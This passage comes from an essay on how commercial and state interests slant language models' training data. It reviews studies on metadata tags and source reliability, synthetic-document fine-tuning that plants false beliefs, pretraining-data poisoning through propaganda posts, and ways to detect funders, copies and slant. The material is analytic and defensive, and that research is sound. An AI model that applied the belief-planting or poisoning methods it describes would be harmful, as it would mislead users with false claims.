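Tags can also make a model worse at interpreting short, untagged prompts. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Each grammar was defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules. In half of the training examples, a tag revealed some or all of those choices. The researchers then gave each model the start of a string without a tag and checked whether it could finish the string grammatically.

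| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without tags | Tags revealed three choices | Tags revealed all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

Given five-symbol prompts, the models trained with detailed tags almost always failed. Probes could hardly identify the grammar from these models' internal states, but could identify it from those of the model trained without tags. With longer prompts, these models caught up with the untagged one, and the partly tagged models did slightly better than it. When the researchers also supplied tags at test time, the models trained with tags predicted the strings much better.

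Questions to a chatbot are often short. A woman who types "is an AMH test worth it" gives the model little evidence about whether to answer like a shop or a researcher. If tags had identified the source throughout training, the model might be worse at inferring which to imitate when the tag is missing. That is a reason to tag every question, although real language gives many more clues than a string of five symbols.

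*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports a milder version of the same pattern in real web text. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, leaving the tag empty in a random 10% of the text instead of saving the untagged text for the end. The model trained with full web addresses as tags needed only 60 billion tokens to match the final score of a model trained without tags. But this gain appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples, which gave the tagged model an average of 47.8%, against 46.7% for the untagged one. Without examples, the averages were 46.9% and 46.7%.

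Tags for quality, or for topic and format, gave no such gain. MeCo's two-phase schedule didn't either, leaving the average with five examples at 46.7%. Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in the data, models or tests could explain why they didn't reproduce the earlier result. The benefit of web addresses has therefore held up better than the benefit of MeCo's schedule.

Topic and format tags did prove useful for steering. A fitting tag on the question raised the average from 46.7% to 47.5%. Fan and colleagues also tried strengthening a tag's effect with this rule:

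adjusted score = score without tag + γ × (score with tag − score without tag)

The scores are the model's ratings of each possible next token, before it turns them into probabilities. If γ (gamma) is 0, the tag has no effect. If it is 1, the model follows the tag, and above 1 the rule exaggerates the tag's influence. In principle, a developer could use a negative γ with a "seller" tag to push answers away from what is typical of sellers' text. That would also push answers away from true things that sellers say more often than other people do.

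*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that quality scores did speed up training when they were fine-grained. A three-level score placed before the text had no effect, while one at least ten times finer worked about as well as a web address. Combining the finer score with the web address brought no further gain by the end of training. When the tag came after the text and the model had to predict it, the three-level score helped a little, raising the average from 46.7% to 47.1%.

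A tag that only marks a text as "interested" or "independent" is as coarse as the score that failed to speed up training. Incentive tags have a different purpose, so they could still work, but the failure is weak evidence that a model would get little use from such a coarse label. Placing the tag at the end of the text looks more promising, because the model would have to learn the signs of a paid text to predict the tag.

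### Implicit meta-learning

In the experiments so far, tags helped models predict text. Discounting a source also requires the tag to change how much the model learns from a document. The best evidence that this can happen comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024). In implicit meta-learning, a model learns through ordinary training to absorb more from documents whose tags have appeared with useful content.

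The researchers gave 4,000 famous people aliases made of random letters. A "definition" consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, in that order, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Separate documents contained questions and answers about the aliases, for example that xyz was a queen. The two tags were also random strings, so neither had a prior meaning for the model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters.

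In the first stage of fine-tuning, definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training text, while definitions with the other tag never did. For example, if a definition with the unreliable tag identified "abc" as Socrates, the answers about abc described someone else.

The second stage contained only definitions, for new aliases and new people. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it matched the definition, whichever tag the definition had. The two sets of definitions differed only in their tags, so any difference in accuracy between them had to come from what the model had learned about the tags in the first stage.

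The model answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag, even though it had predicted both sets of definitions equally well during the second stage. The gap was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it was larger when the question asked whose name the alias stood for.

When each tag accompanied true definitions half the time, the tags had no effect on what the model absorbed. As the tags became more accurate, the model absorbed definitions with the reliable tag increasingly more than those with the unreliable one. At 95% accuracy, it absorbed even false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, although questions and answers in the same training text contradicted the false ones. Incentive tags carry the same risk, because a ghostwritten paper influences a model more when its tag is usually reliable.

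The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, partly because the task requires facts about the people, and small models store fewer of them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found a weak version of the effect in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, so it doesn't depend on knowledge from pretraining.

They explain the effect mainly by the small adjustments that training makes to a model after each example. After the first stage, the adjustment from a definition with the reliable tag was closer in direction to the adjustment from its questions and answers, so learning the definition also helped with the questions. The researchers measured this similarity but don't know what produces it, and the whole effect weakened as they increased the number of examples in each adjustment.

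The second stage also included definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen. On direct questions about names, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers can't explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two stages into one. If the same thing happened with incentive tags, a page with an unfamiliar tag could have more influence than a page from a source with a perfect record. A developer would at least need to tag every document, using "interest unknown" where necessary, and make sure the model had seen each tag many times.

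These experiments all used artificial data, in which each tag marked a source that was usually right or usually wrong. A seller is a harder case because most of what it says may be true, and how much to trust it depends on the claim.

### When credibility hardly mattered

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in more natural documents and found almost none. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each claim. The documents included news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and all of them took the claim for granted. After training, the model often applied the claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged.

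In one experiment, the researchers rewrote the documents to look more or less credible. One version named well-known people and institutions, another used believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. The three versions were about equally effective. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made many documents more generic.

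The content of the documents mattered much more than their source. Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set of documents and got large improvements by making them consistent with one another and having them state the claim directly. Making them more realistic helped much less. The model typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. With the total held at 40,000, more varied documents made the model apply the claim more widely. A trade whose members publish the same message in many forms would meet these conditions without any coordination.

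These results don't refute implicit meta-learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first gave their model many examples in which one tag marked true claims and the other marked false ones. In the cake experiment, every document supported the same false claim, so the model had no reliable source to compare with an unreliable one. It could rely only on what it had learned about the named institutions' reputations in pretraining, which made no visible difference. The ablation also compared famous names with unknown or missing ones, and didn't include a writer with an obvious motive to mislead.

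In the same study, a model trained on many documents about one claim tended to bring the subject up in unrelated conversations. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by putting the same meaningless marker before every synthetic document, excluding the marker from the training loss, and mixing in ordinary web pages. The model then mentioned the claim less often unprompted, but largely continued to treat it as true. Auditors who counted only how often a chatbot volunteered a seller's claim could therefore conclude that a tag had worked when the chatbot still treated the claim as true.

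### Documents marked as fiction

A written warning on a training document can fail even when it is unambiguous. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents containing false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document had notices before and after it stating that the claims were untrue. One notice included the words "The scenario presented is wholly imaginary from beginning to end". Across four tests, the trained models treated the claims as fiction only about 9% of the time, no more often than models trained on the same documents without notices.

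Penman then left the notices out and changed the training process. After a model reads a document, the training procedure calculates a gradient, which specifies how to adjust each of the model's internal numbers. Penman built a small add-on network, called Goggles, that edits the gradient before the adjustment. To train Goggles, Penman first gave the base model a document in its prompt with a statement that it was fiction, and saved the answers. Goggles then learned to edit gradients so that a model trained on the document without the statement would answer in the same way. Once trained, Goggles worked on documents about new subjects.

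| Answers that treated the claim as false | Sheeran | Invented dentist | Invented novelists | Other invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no notices | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Ordinary training, notices | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Edited gradient, "fiction" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Edited gradient, planted by a named group | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

Penman reports an overall figure of about 91% for the edited gradient, although the four rates in the "fiction" row average 88%. Both figures are very different from the result with the notices. The model could understand the notices well in a prompt, but it didn't apply that understanding to what it learned in ordinary training.

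Of these experiments, the one in the last row of the table comes closest to an incentive tag. Its add-on taught the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents to test whether a model would repeat false claims. The trained models rejected the claims and often named this origin when a question was about whether something was real, but they never did so on neutral questions. A model can therefore learn where a claim came from and mention it only when relevant.

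But the description of the origin also said that the claims were fabricated, so the model only had to reject them. A model should partly believe a seller's page. The saved answers used to train the add-on would have to discount the seller's claims by the right amount, and the models that Wu and colleagues tested did this poorly with real advertisements. An add-on trained on their answers would presumably learn their mistakes. The method has also been tried only with small add-ons to one model with 8 billion parameters, and each new description of a source needs its own add-on, which takes about 12 hours to train on 16 high-end processors.

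"Wholly imaginary" has a clear meaning but made no difference, whereas a random string used as a tag had some effect once the rest of the training text had shown how reliable the tagged statements were. A small test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues is consistent with this. They skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model showed better uptake of "is" statements than "is not" statements when asked directly for a name, but not when asked about the person's life. An incentive tag such as "this writer profits from your belief" will probably be as weak as the notices unless the training text also contains evidence of how such writers were wrong.

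### The problem of the dominant source

The central difficulty is where that evidence comes from. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. In the random-string experiment, the "reliable" tag marked definitions that agreed with the rest of the training text, and the researchers made sure that text was right. On the web, a source can agree with most other text because it also wrote most of that text.

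The 1,000 invented documents show how this could work. Suppose that a tag's reputation depends on how often a statement under it agrees with a randomly chosen statement about the same product. Overall, 75% of the statements are favourable. A seller's statement agrees with the random one 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), and an independent writer's agrees 45% of the time.

| Text used for comparison | Sellers' statements agree | Independent writers' statements agree |
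|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 documents | 70% | 45% |
| Independent documents only | 42% | 52% |

The sellers look like the better source by the first standard. A model that learned by that standard would absorb more from them, so the tag would make the slant worse. This is an inference that nobody has measured with an interested source, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that "consistent-seeming support from prevalent data", such as conspiracy theories, could easily mislead models about which sources to trust. Krestnikov's small models give some further reason for concern, because they stopped favouring right answers once the wrong ones all followed a single rule.

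Real text is somewhat less misleading than the text in these experiments because rival companies contradict one another, customers complain, and lawsuits and later studies expose some false claims. If every document carried an accurate tag, a model might also learn separate views for sellers and independent writers instead of one reputation for each. The danger is greatest where a single interested party supplies much of the text and nobody is free to contradict it, as with government-controlled media in a language with few speakers.

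### A trusted set of independent answers

A developer could supply the missing comparison by collecting questions whose answers are known from independent work, then training the model on those answers together with tagged claims about the same subjects. The model would then learn how reliable each tag is from how well its claims match the trusted answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly suggest that training on unbiased data as a reliable source could help against misinformation and bias, to the extent that anyone can produce such data.

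The original documents would easily outweigh a small trusted set. In the invented case, the sellers lose their advantage only when fewer than half of the statements used for comparison are favourable. If 40% of the trusted answers are favourable, the same share as in the independent documents, the developer would need more than 2,500 of them to outweigh the original 1,000 documents. Repeating each answer or giving it extra weight would reduce that number. The developer would also need fewer answers if they covered subjects on which sellers have published little and the model applied what it learned about sellers to other subjects.

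The answers should include many cases in which the interested source was right, or the model will learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) took this precaution in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, although they wanted the model to act on any claim placed in a special tag. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents that each followed a tag stating the document's underlying claim, and they included some true claims.

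The original model acted on new tagged claims, without citing the tag as its source, in 9% of its answers to simple questions. After training on 100 different claims, it did so in 65% of answers, and after training on 10,000, in 86%. This suggests that a model can learn to use the information in a readable tag, even about a subject it has never seen tagged, if the training examples are many and varied. A model trained on a trusted set that covered only hormone tests might learn nothing about sellers of supplements. But Sutradhar and Roger put the tag in the prompt with the question, so their result is little evidence of how a model trained on tagged documents would answer a question without a tag.

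Someone also has to decide which answers to trust. For a blood test, cohort studies by researchers with nothing to sell are a reasonable choice. For glyphosate, Monsanto's critics and the regulators would each propose a different set, and some of the critics have interests too. For a question about a government's record, the only available figures may be the official statistics that are in dispute. Companies and governments would have good reason to lobby for a place in the set, because a source that the developer automatically trusts would influence the reputation of all the others.

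To test incentive tags directly while avoiding such disputes, researchers could start by inventing several thousand products and writing pages about them, with tags that identify the author as a seller or an independent reviewer. Sellers would praise bad products nearly as often as good ones, while reviewers would mostly praise the good ones. The training text would also include trustworthy test results for half of the products, but only a single favourable page for each of the others. If the model had learned how much to trust each kind of author, a seller's praise for one of these untested products should raise its confidence in the product only slightly, and a reviewer's praise should raise it much more, even when the question has no tag. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with sellers writing most of the test results, to see whether the model comes to trust a dominant source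 because its praise matches results it also wrote.

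## Detection methods and remedies other than tags

Before a developer can tag, filter or discount a document, someone has to find out who had a stake in it. This is fairly easy when whoever paid for the document is on record, but very hard otherwise. Researchers can also look for a slant in a finished model's answers without examining the documents. The studies of funding and payments below concern companies, and the one real case of filtering concerns a government. The experiments on copied news used claims in which nobody had a stake.

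### Finding the payer

Matching copied phrases worked for Chinese state media but would find little on hormone test sellers' pages, because the sellers don't share a script. Research papers are easier to check, because many contain a statement about funding and conflicts of interest. *Assessment of transparency indicators across the biomedical literature* describes rules that find these statements by searching for phrases such as "competing interests". Someone then has to read each statement and work out which organisations are companies.

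DeBono, Amar and colleagues automated much of that reading in *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry* (2025). They took 2,046 studies from the World Health Organization's cancer reviews of benzene, cobalt and the sweetener aspartame. A program called InfluenceMapper extracts the acknowledgements, funding notes and conflict statements from each paper. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini then lists every organisation it finds there, with its relationship to the study and to each author. The researchers themselves decided which organisations were companies or took money from companies.

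When the program reported that a company had funded a study, it was right at least 98% of the time for each substance. When it reported that a company had given a particular author a research grant, it was right only 54% to 83% of the time. DeBono and colleagues did not measure how many relationships the program missed.

The search for industry ties certainly missed some, because it could find only what authors disclosed. In 52 studies, at least one author worked for a company or an industry-funded body but disclosed no such relationship. The researchers identified 320 organisations as industry and couldn't determine whether another 1,492 were. None of the 2,046 studies disclosed that a company had written it, but the ghostwritten glyphosate review didn't disclose that either.

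Payment registers can reveal payments that authors did not declare. Coderre-Ball and Phillips (2024), in *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research*, used Open Payments, a public US database of what drug and device companies pay doctors. They looked up the 247 American doctors who had written 56 studies of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant for prolapse and incontinence. In 47 of the studies, at least one of these doctors had received more than $100 around the time of publication without declaring it.

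Disclosure seems more complete in other fields. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars*, which covers drugs for bowel disease, 77% of the authors with relevant payments had disclosed them fully. About 10% of all the authors had an undisclosed payment, compared with 49% of the doctors in the mesh studies. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations*, which covers a surgeons' conference, puts the share with significant undisclosed payments at 12%.

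Much of the gap may come from what each study counted. Coderre-Ball and Phillips included payments from every drug and device company, whether or not it made mesh, so a few free lunches from an unrelated company would count. Over a third of the doctors who received money had undeclared totals of $1,000 or less. Anyone who labels training documents has to decide whether payments like these are a conflict of interest, and that decision could change the share of conflicted authors by a factor of several.

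The register also leaves out payments to family members, to institutions, to researchers who aren't doctors, and to anyone outside the United States. It records money from manufacturers but not from the lawyers who sue them, so a developer who relied on it would label only one side of a dispute like the one over glyphosate. It doesn't cover people who write ordinary web pages.

### Finding copies

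A developer who can't identify who paid for twenty articles may still be able to tell that they come from one source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) looked for copied text in 200,000 English news articles. Their program splits the start of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and links two articles from different outlets if at least 60% of their combined sequences appear in both.

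The program linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy elsewhere. This is a minimum, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and lacked many of the matching copies. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 123 shared a source. Most of these were news agency stories or articles that one owner had run in several papers, and only eight were press releases. The 27 errors all came from standard text such as login pages. After the researchers removed lines that appeared in at least 20 articles, 97% of the remaining links were correct.

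Repeated sentences don't always mean copying. *Rewrite the News* (2026), which traces reused sentences between news agencies, found that some peaks in repetition came from shared templates for covering closely related events.

The matching program caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore added a second test, which compares names, dates and figures. A reworded article usually keeps those in the original, while a reporter who has done separate work tends to add new ones. If fewer than 40% of the items in the later article are new, the test treats it as a copy.

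This method caught 91% of the articles that one model, phi4, had reworded, and 74% when phi4 also had instructions to invent details. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it recognised just 17% of the articles that journalists had developed from the same agency story, interview or press release, because journalists add details of their own. The sellers' pages about AMH would be even harder to match, because most of them probably don't derive from one another.

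### Scoring reliability

Some tools score how far a reader can trust a page. *TRACE* (Chandra, El Filali and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to predict such a score, from 0.1 to 1, using more than 140,000 statements from web articles. Each statement started with a score based on three services that rate news outlets. To get enough low scores, the researchers damaged many of the texts, for example by altering numbers or replacing words with their opposites, and reduced the scores accordingly. On 500 recent articles, the model's predictions were off by 0.10 on average.

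The score is reliable enough to separate good text from bad, but it measures accuracy and logic, regardless of who paid for the text. None of the eight kinds of damage involved leaving out an inconvenient fact. A test company's calm explainer could therefore score highly, as it could with the quality filters that developers use on web text.

Relying on a publisher's reputation can lead a model to overlook warning signs in an article. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) placed the same news articles under different mastheads and asked an image-reading model whether the source was credible. The model's probability of answering yes rather than no ranged from about 1% for the *National Enquirer* to 99.8% for *The New York Times*, and its ranking of eight outlets was close to a professional rating service's. But when a respected masthead appeared above an article with obvious warning signs,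 the model still tended to call it credible. An interested party that places an article in a respected outlet would benefit from this tendency.

### Comparing answers with experts and sellers

A researcher can start looking for a slant in a model's answers without first finding out who paid for the text it was trained on. This requires the positions of the model, the interested writers and independent experts on the same questions. Only questions on which the experts and the interested writers disagree are useful. For the AMH test, one such question is whether it predicts how likely a woman is to conceive.

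Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the left or right leanings of models with those of their training text. A political leaning isn't the same as a stake in an issue. They gave several open models 239 policy statements, each in 72 versions, and sampled 30 answers to every version. From the answers they calculated how consistently each model supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state.

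They then used another model to classify the stances in a sample of each training set. In a test on 200 hand-labelled documents, this classifier found 88% of the stances, and 77% of those it reported were correct. Across the eight policies, the average correlation between a model's stances and those in its training text was 0.88.

The similarity of the training sets weakens this evidence that the models learned their politics from the text. The sets' stances had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably have matched a training set it had never seen almost as well as its own. A study of sellers' influence would have the same problem if every large crawl contained similar sales pages.

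### An audit from start to finish

Changing one detail of a question while keeping the rest the same rules out many other explanations for a slant. The comparisons of state media's influence in Chinese and English changed only the language. Trabelsi and colleagues' audit of enthusiasm for AI is the best worked example for a commercial subject, because it rules out alternative explanations one by one.

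Trabelsi and colleagues began with 20 open questions about what to study, where to invest, which career to choose and what business to start. They wrote five versions of each and used a fixed list of AI terms to decide which answers counted as recommending AI. The models could not search the web, so retrieved advertisements can't explain the results. The researchers then moved on to numbers they could check against government records.

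| Other possible explanation | How the audit dealt with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One unusual wording caused it | Five wordings of every question | AI appeared in 57% to 86% of lists, depending on the model |
| AI jobs really do pay more | Compared estimates with reported pay for matched jobs | Models overestimated AI pay by 7.5 points more |
| Something else about the jobs suggested high pay | Changed only the job title | Estimates rose by 10.2%, against a real difference of 2.7% |
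| The model that labelled the job titles favours AI | Left that model out, and had an expert check 200 labels | The gap was 7.7 points, and the expert agreed with 190 labels |
| Models overrate technology in general | Compared AI degrees with computer science degrees alone | Estimates for AI degrees were 39% higher relative to the real numbers |
| One or two extreme models caused it | Left out the two with the largest effects on degrees | The excess on degrees fell from 28% to 19% |

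The computer science comparison used only 84 yearly records, so the 39% is rough. Together, though, these checks leave little doubt that the models rate AI too highly. They don't show whether promotional text is the reason, because testing that would require access to the training text.

### Tracing answers and retraining

The simplest way to trace an answer is to search the training text for its wording, but this is possible only when the developer has published that text. Ceron and colleagues mention a search tool for ROOTS, the training set of the open model BLOOM, that finds exact and approximate matches. If a chatbot repeated a distinctive passage from the glyphosate review, a search could show which documents contained it, including government pages that had quoted it without naming Monsanto.

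A match between an answer and a training document shows where the model could have learned the passage, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. A model may also pick up a framing without repeating the words. An answer that says an AMH test "can be a helpful starting point" may reflect hundreds of pages, none of which contains that phrase. More elaborate methods estimate how much each training document raised the probability of an answer. They work better for a single fact than for a general tone, because a tone can come from many documents that each contribute too little to stand out.

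Retraining gives better evidence of cause. Waight and colleagues trained an existing model further on state news, and the opposite experiment would leave out a group of sources from the start. Researchers would train two small models on the same text, except that one would get other pages about hormone tests in place of the sellers' pages. Both models need the same amount of text on the subject, because a model trained on less text about AMH might give more cautious answers for that reason alone.

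Even this would measure only the sellers' direct influence, because any articles in which journalists and bloggers repeated the sellers' claims would remain in both training sets. A small model may also absorb framing differently from a large one.

### Filtering by topic

The Latvian company Tilde tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of its language model, which has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company first removed websites on lists of banned domains, such as the one kept by Latvia's media regulator.

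Bergmanis and colleagues still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the Russian text that was left. A list of known sites would have missed most of the state wording in Chinese too. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics by which words tended to occur together, and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

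Filtering by topic catches propaganda on sites that no list includes, and a loss of 5% is small. But the filter removes every side of the argument. A Russian journalist's report against the war has much the same keywords as a ministry's statement in favour of it, and the filter would remove an article defending gay people along with one attacking them. When a user asks in Russian about the war, the model may have to rely on what it learned from other languages. We also don't know whether the filter made the answers less slanted, because the benchmarks that Bergmanis and colleagues used to compare the base model with its rivals test grammar, reading, reasoning and exam knowledge.

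The same approach would work poorly on commercial text. Deleting all text about fertility tests would remove the cohort studies along with the sellers' pages. Deleting only the sellers' pages would lose less, but it would still discard any information that only the manufacturers have published.

A filter list can also reflect the interests of whoever draws it up. Tilde relied partly on a regulator in a country with its own interest in how people describe the war. I think that was defensible, since the list targets outlets linked to propaganda and disinformation. But a government could use the same procedure with different keywords to keep its critics out of a model, and users would see only that the model knew little about certain subjects. Publishing the keywords and domain lists would at least let outsiders check what a developer had removed.

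### Counting copies once

Removing repeated copies is less drastic than removing a source, and Metales and colleagues measured its effect. In their experiment, a language model acting as a judge read short reports of a claim and decided whether a smaller model should learn it. They inserted the claims, some true and some false, into real news articles. The judge saw either every report or only the earliest one from each group of linked copies. The table shows how often phi4, as judge, accepted a claim.

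| Claims | Every report | One report per group |
|---|---|---|
| False, copied word for word | 57% | 9% |
| False, reworded by a model | 67% | 14% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| False, from two sources that coordinate without copying | 62% | 61% |
| True | 51% | 49% |

The 9% figure makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had used the same detector to find those copies. The reworded articles don't have this problem, and the improvement on them is still large. The smaller model also improved when it trained only on what phi4 had accepted. The share of reworded lies about invented people that it learned fell from 93% to 26%.

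Removing copies lowered the share of true claims that the judge accepted, by 2.4 percentage points with phi4 and by 10 points with Llama 3.2, a smaller model that relied more on repetition. A stricter rule, which used no judge and accepted any claim with two separate sources, rejected half of the true claims because only one source had reported them. For many products, the manufacturer is the only source of some facts, so a rule like that would discard much of the manufacturer's expertise.

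The case in the fourth row, where removing copies did almost nothing, is the closest to that of sellers who make the same claim independently. The experiment also suggests that copies matter more for a judge than for a model in training. Without a judge, a model trained on every copy learned 86% of the lies about invented people, and one trained on only one copy of each claim learned 83%. This may not hold for ordinary pretraining, because the researchers drilled the small model on each claim and kept returning to earlier ones.

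Developers already remove many duplicates for other reasons. For most of its languages, Tilde deleted any document in which more than half of the paragraphs largely repeated earlier text. Schuster and colleagues warn against removing duplicates without considering their sources. If a manufacturer and an independent laboratory publish the same figure, deleting one copy also deletes the record that both reported it. A developer could instead keep one copy and list everyone who published it.

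### Giving independent sources more weight

A developer can also keep the sellers' pages and show the model the independent ones more often during training. In the invented case of 700 sellers' documents and 300 independent ones, showing each independent document two and a third times on average would give the two groups equal influence and lower the share of favourable answers from 75% to 65%. To reach 50%, the developer would have to show each independent document more than nine times.

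Repeating text two and a third times is within normal practice, since Tilde repeated text in its smaller languages up to 2.5 times. Repeating it nine times is well beyond that. The more often a model sees the same few documents, the more likely it is to memorise their wording and mistakes. Reweighting also requires knowing which writers are independent, so a ghostwritten review mistaken for independent work would gain influence.

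### Post-training

Post-training is cheaper than changing the pretraining text, and a developer can aim it at a known problem. Schuster and colleagues, for example, used fine-tuning to remove most of the effect of repeating a claim in the prompt. A developer could also fine-tune a model on examples that give the independent evidence on a product before the manufacturer's view.

However, post-training for other purposes can make a slant stronger. Ceron and colleagues had data from several stages of training for one model, OLMo 3. Its main pretraining set contained 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, while its fine-tuning set contained 6.3. The fine-tuning set had less political text, but its stance was significantly stronger than the pretraining set's on five of the eight policies. After fine-tuning, the model still leaned the same way. Nobody had designed the fine-tuning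 data to balance the model's politics, so this result doesn't show that a deliberate attempt would fail.

A developer who tries to correct the slant deliberately needs to know which answers are slanted, and in which direction, for every subject that matters. Someone will probably check the answers on immigration or climate change, but the developer may never learn of a problem with the answers about a hormone test.

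### Naming interested sources in the answer

A chatbot could show the user who is behind a claim instead of trying to correct the answer. This is easiest with retrieval, where the system can trace each page to the site it came from. It is much harder for what a model learned in pretraining, which keeps no record of sources.

Models can ignore a label or read too much into it. Metales and colleagues showed models three identical reports of a false claim with a note that all three came from a single news agency story. The note had no significant effect on Phi4 or Llama 3.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of these claims without the note and none with it. The note showed only that the three reports should count as one, so the model should still have accepted about 64%, the share it accepted when it saw a single report with no note. It also rejected every true claim about invented people that carried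 the note, so it evidently treated the note as a sign that the claim was false.

In Robertson's coin-jar task, a warning about a biased adviser helped only participants who also heard from an honest one. This suggests that an answer should put independent evidence next to the label. An answer about AMH testing might include both the claim by companies selling the test that it is useful for planning and a cohort study's finding of no significant link between a low result and later infertility.

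When both sides of a dispute have interests, the answer should name both. An answer about glyphosate that mentioned Monsanto's role in the 2000 review, but not that some prominent critics have worked for people suing over the chemical, would also be slanted. Such labels make answers longer, and users would soon start skipping them if a chatbot attached them to every trivial claim. They are most useful where the interested source and the independent evidence disagree.

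### How writers could respond

All of these methods give interested sources a reason to publish through someone else. Monsanto's apparent ghostwriting is the clearest documented example, but a company doesn't need to hide its authorship if it can fund an organisation with a neutral name. The Benzene Health Research Consortium, which DeBono and colleagues classify as an industry body, funded five of the benzene studies they examined. The researchers' software had trouble telling such names from those of universities and government institutes, so a person had to check them. They also point to the Center for Truth in Science, which supports research on glyphosate, talcum powder and other disputed products without being open about its own funding.

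In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) conclude that text posted in the public discussion sections of other people's websites could also feasibly reach a model's pretraining data.

Suppose that, in the invented case, a filter removes 90% of the sellers' 700 documents and wrongly removes 5% of the 300 independent ones. The share of favourable answers falls from 75% to 50%. If the sellers then publish half of their documents through third parties that the filter treats as independent, the share rises to 68%. Reweighting would do even worse, because it would multiply the disguised documents along with the independent ones.

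Language models also make it easy to reword a press release for a hundred sites, and simple copy detection misses the reworded versions. Metales and colleagues suggest checking who owns each outlet, when each article appeared, and whether several articles share the same mistake or quotation. Timing can also be a clue in research. DeBono and colleagues noticed that many of the aspartame studies appeared after 2019, when advisers to the World Health Organization's cancer agency made the sweetener a high priority for review. They take this as a possible sign of commercial interest, although independent researchers may have responded to the same announcement.

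Developers can't force hidden funders to reveal themselves, but journals and regulators have more power to do so. DeBono and colleagues want every journal to publish funding and conflicts of interest in a standard form, in the public data that accompanies each article. That would make honest disclosures much easier for developers to use. But it would have exposed Monsanto's role in the glyphosate review only if the authors had disclosed it.
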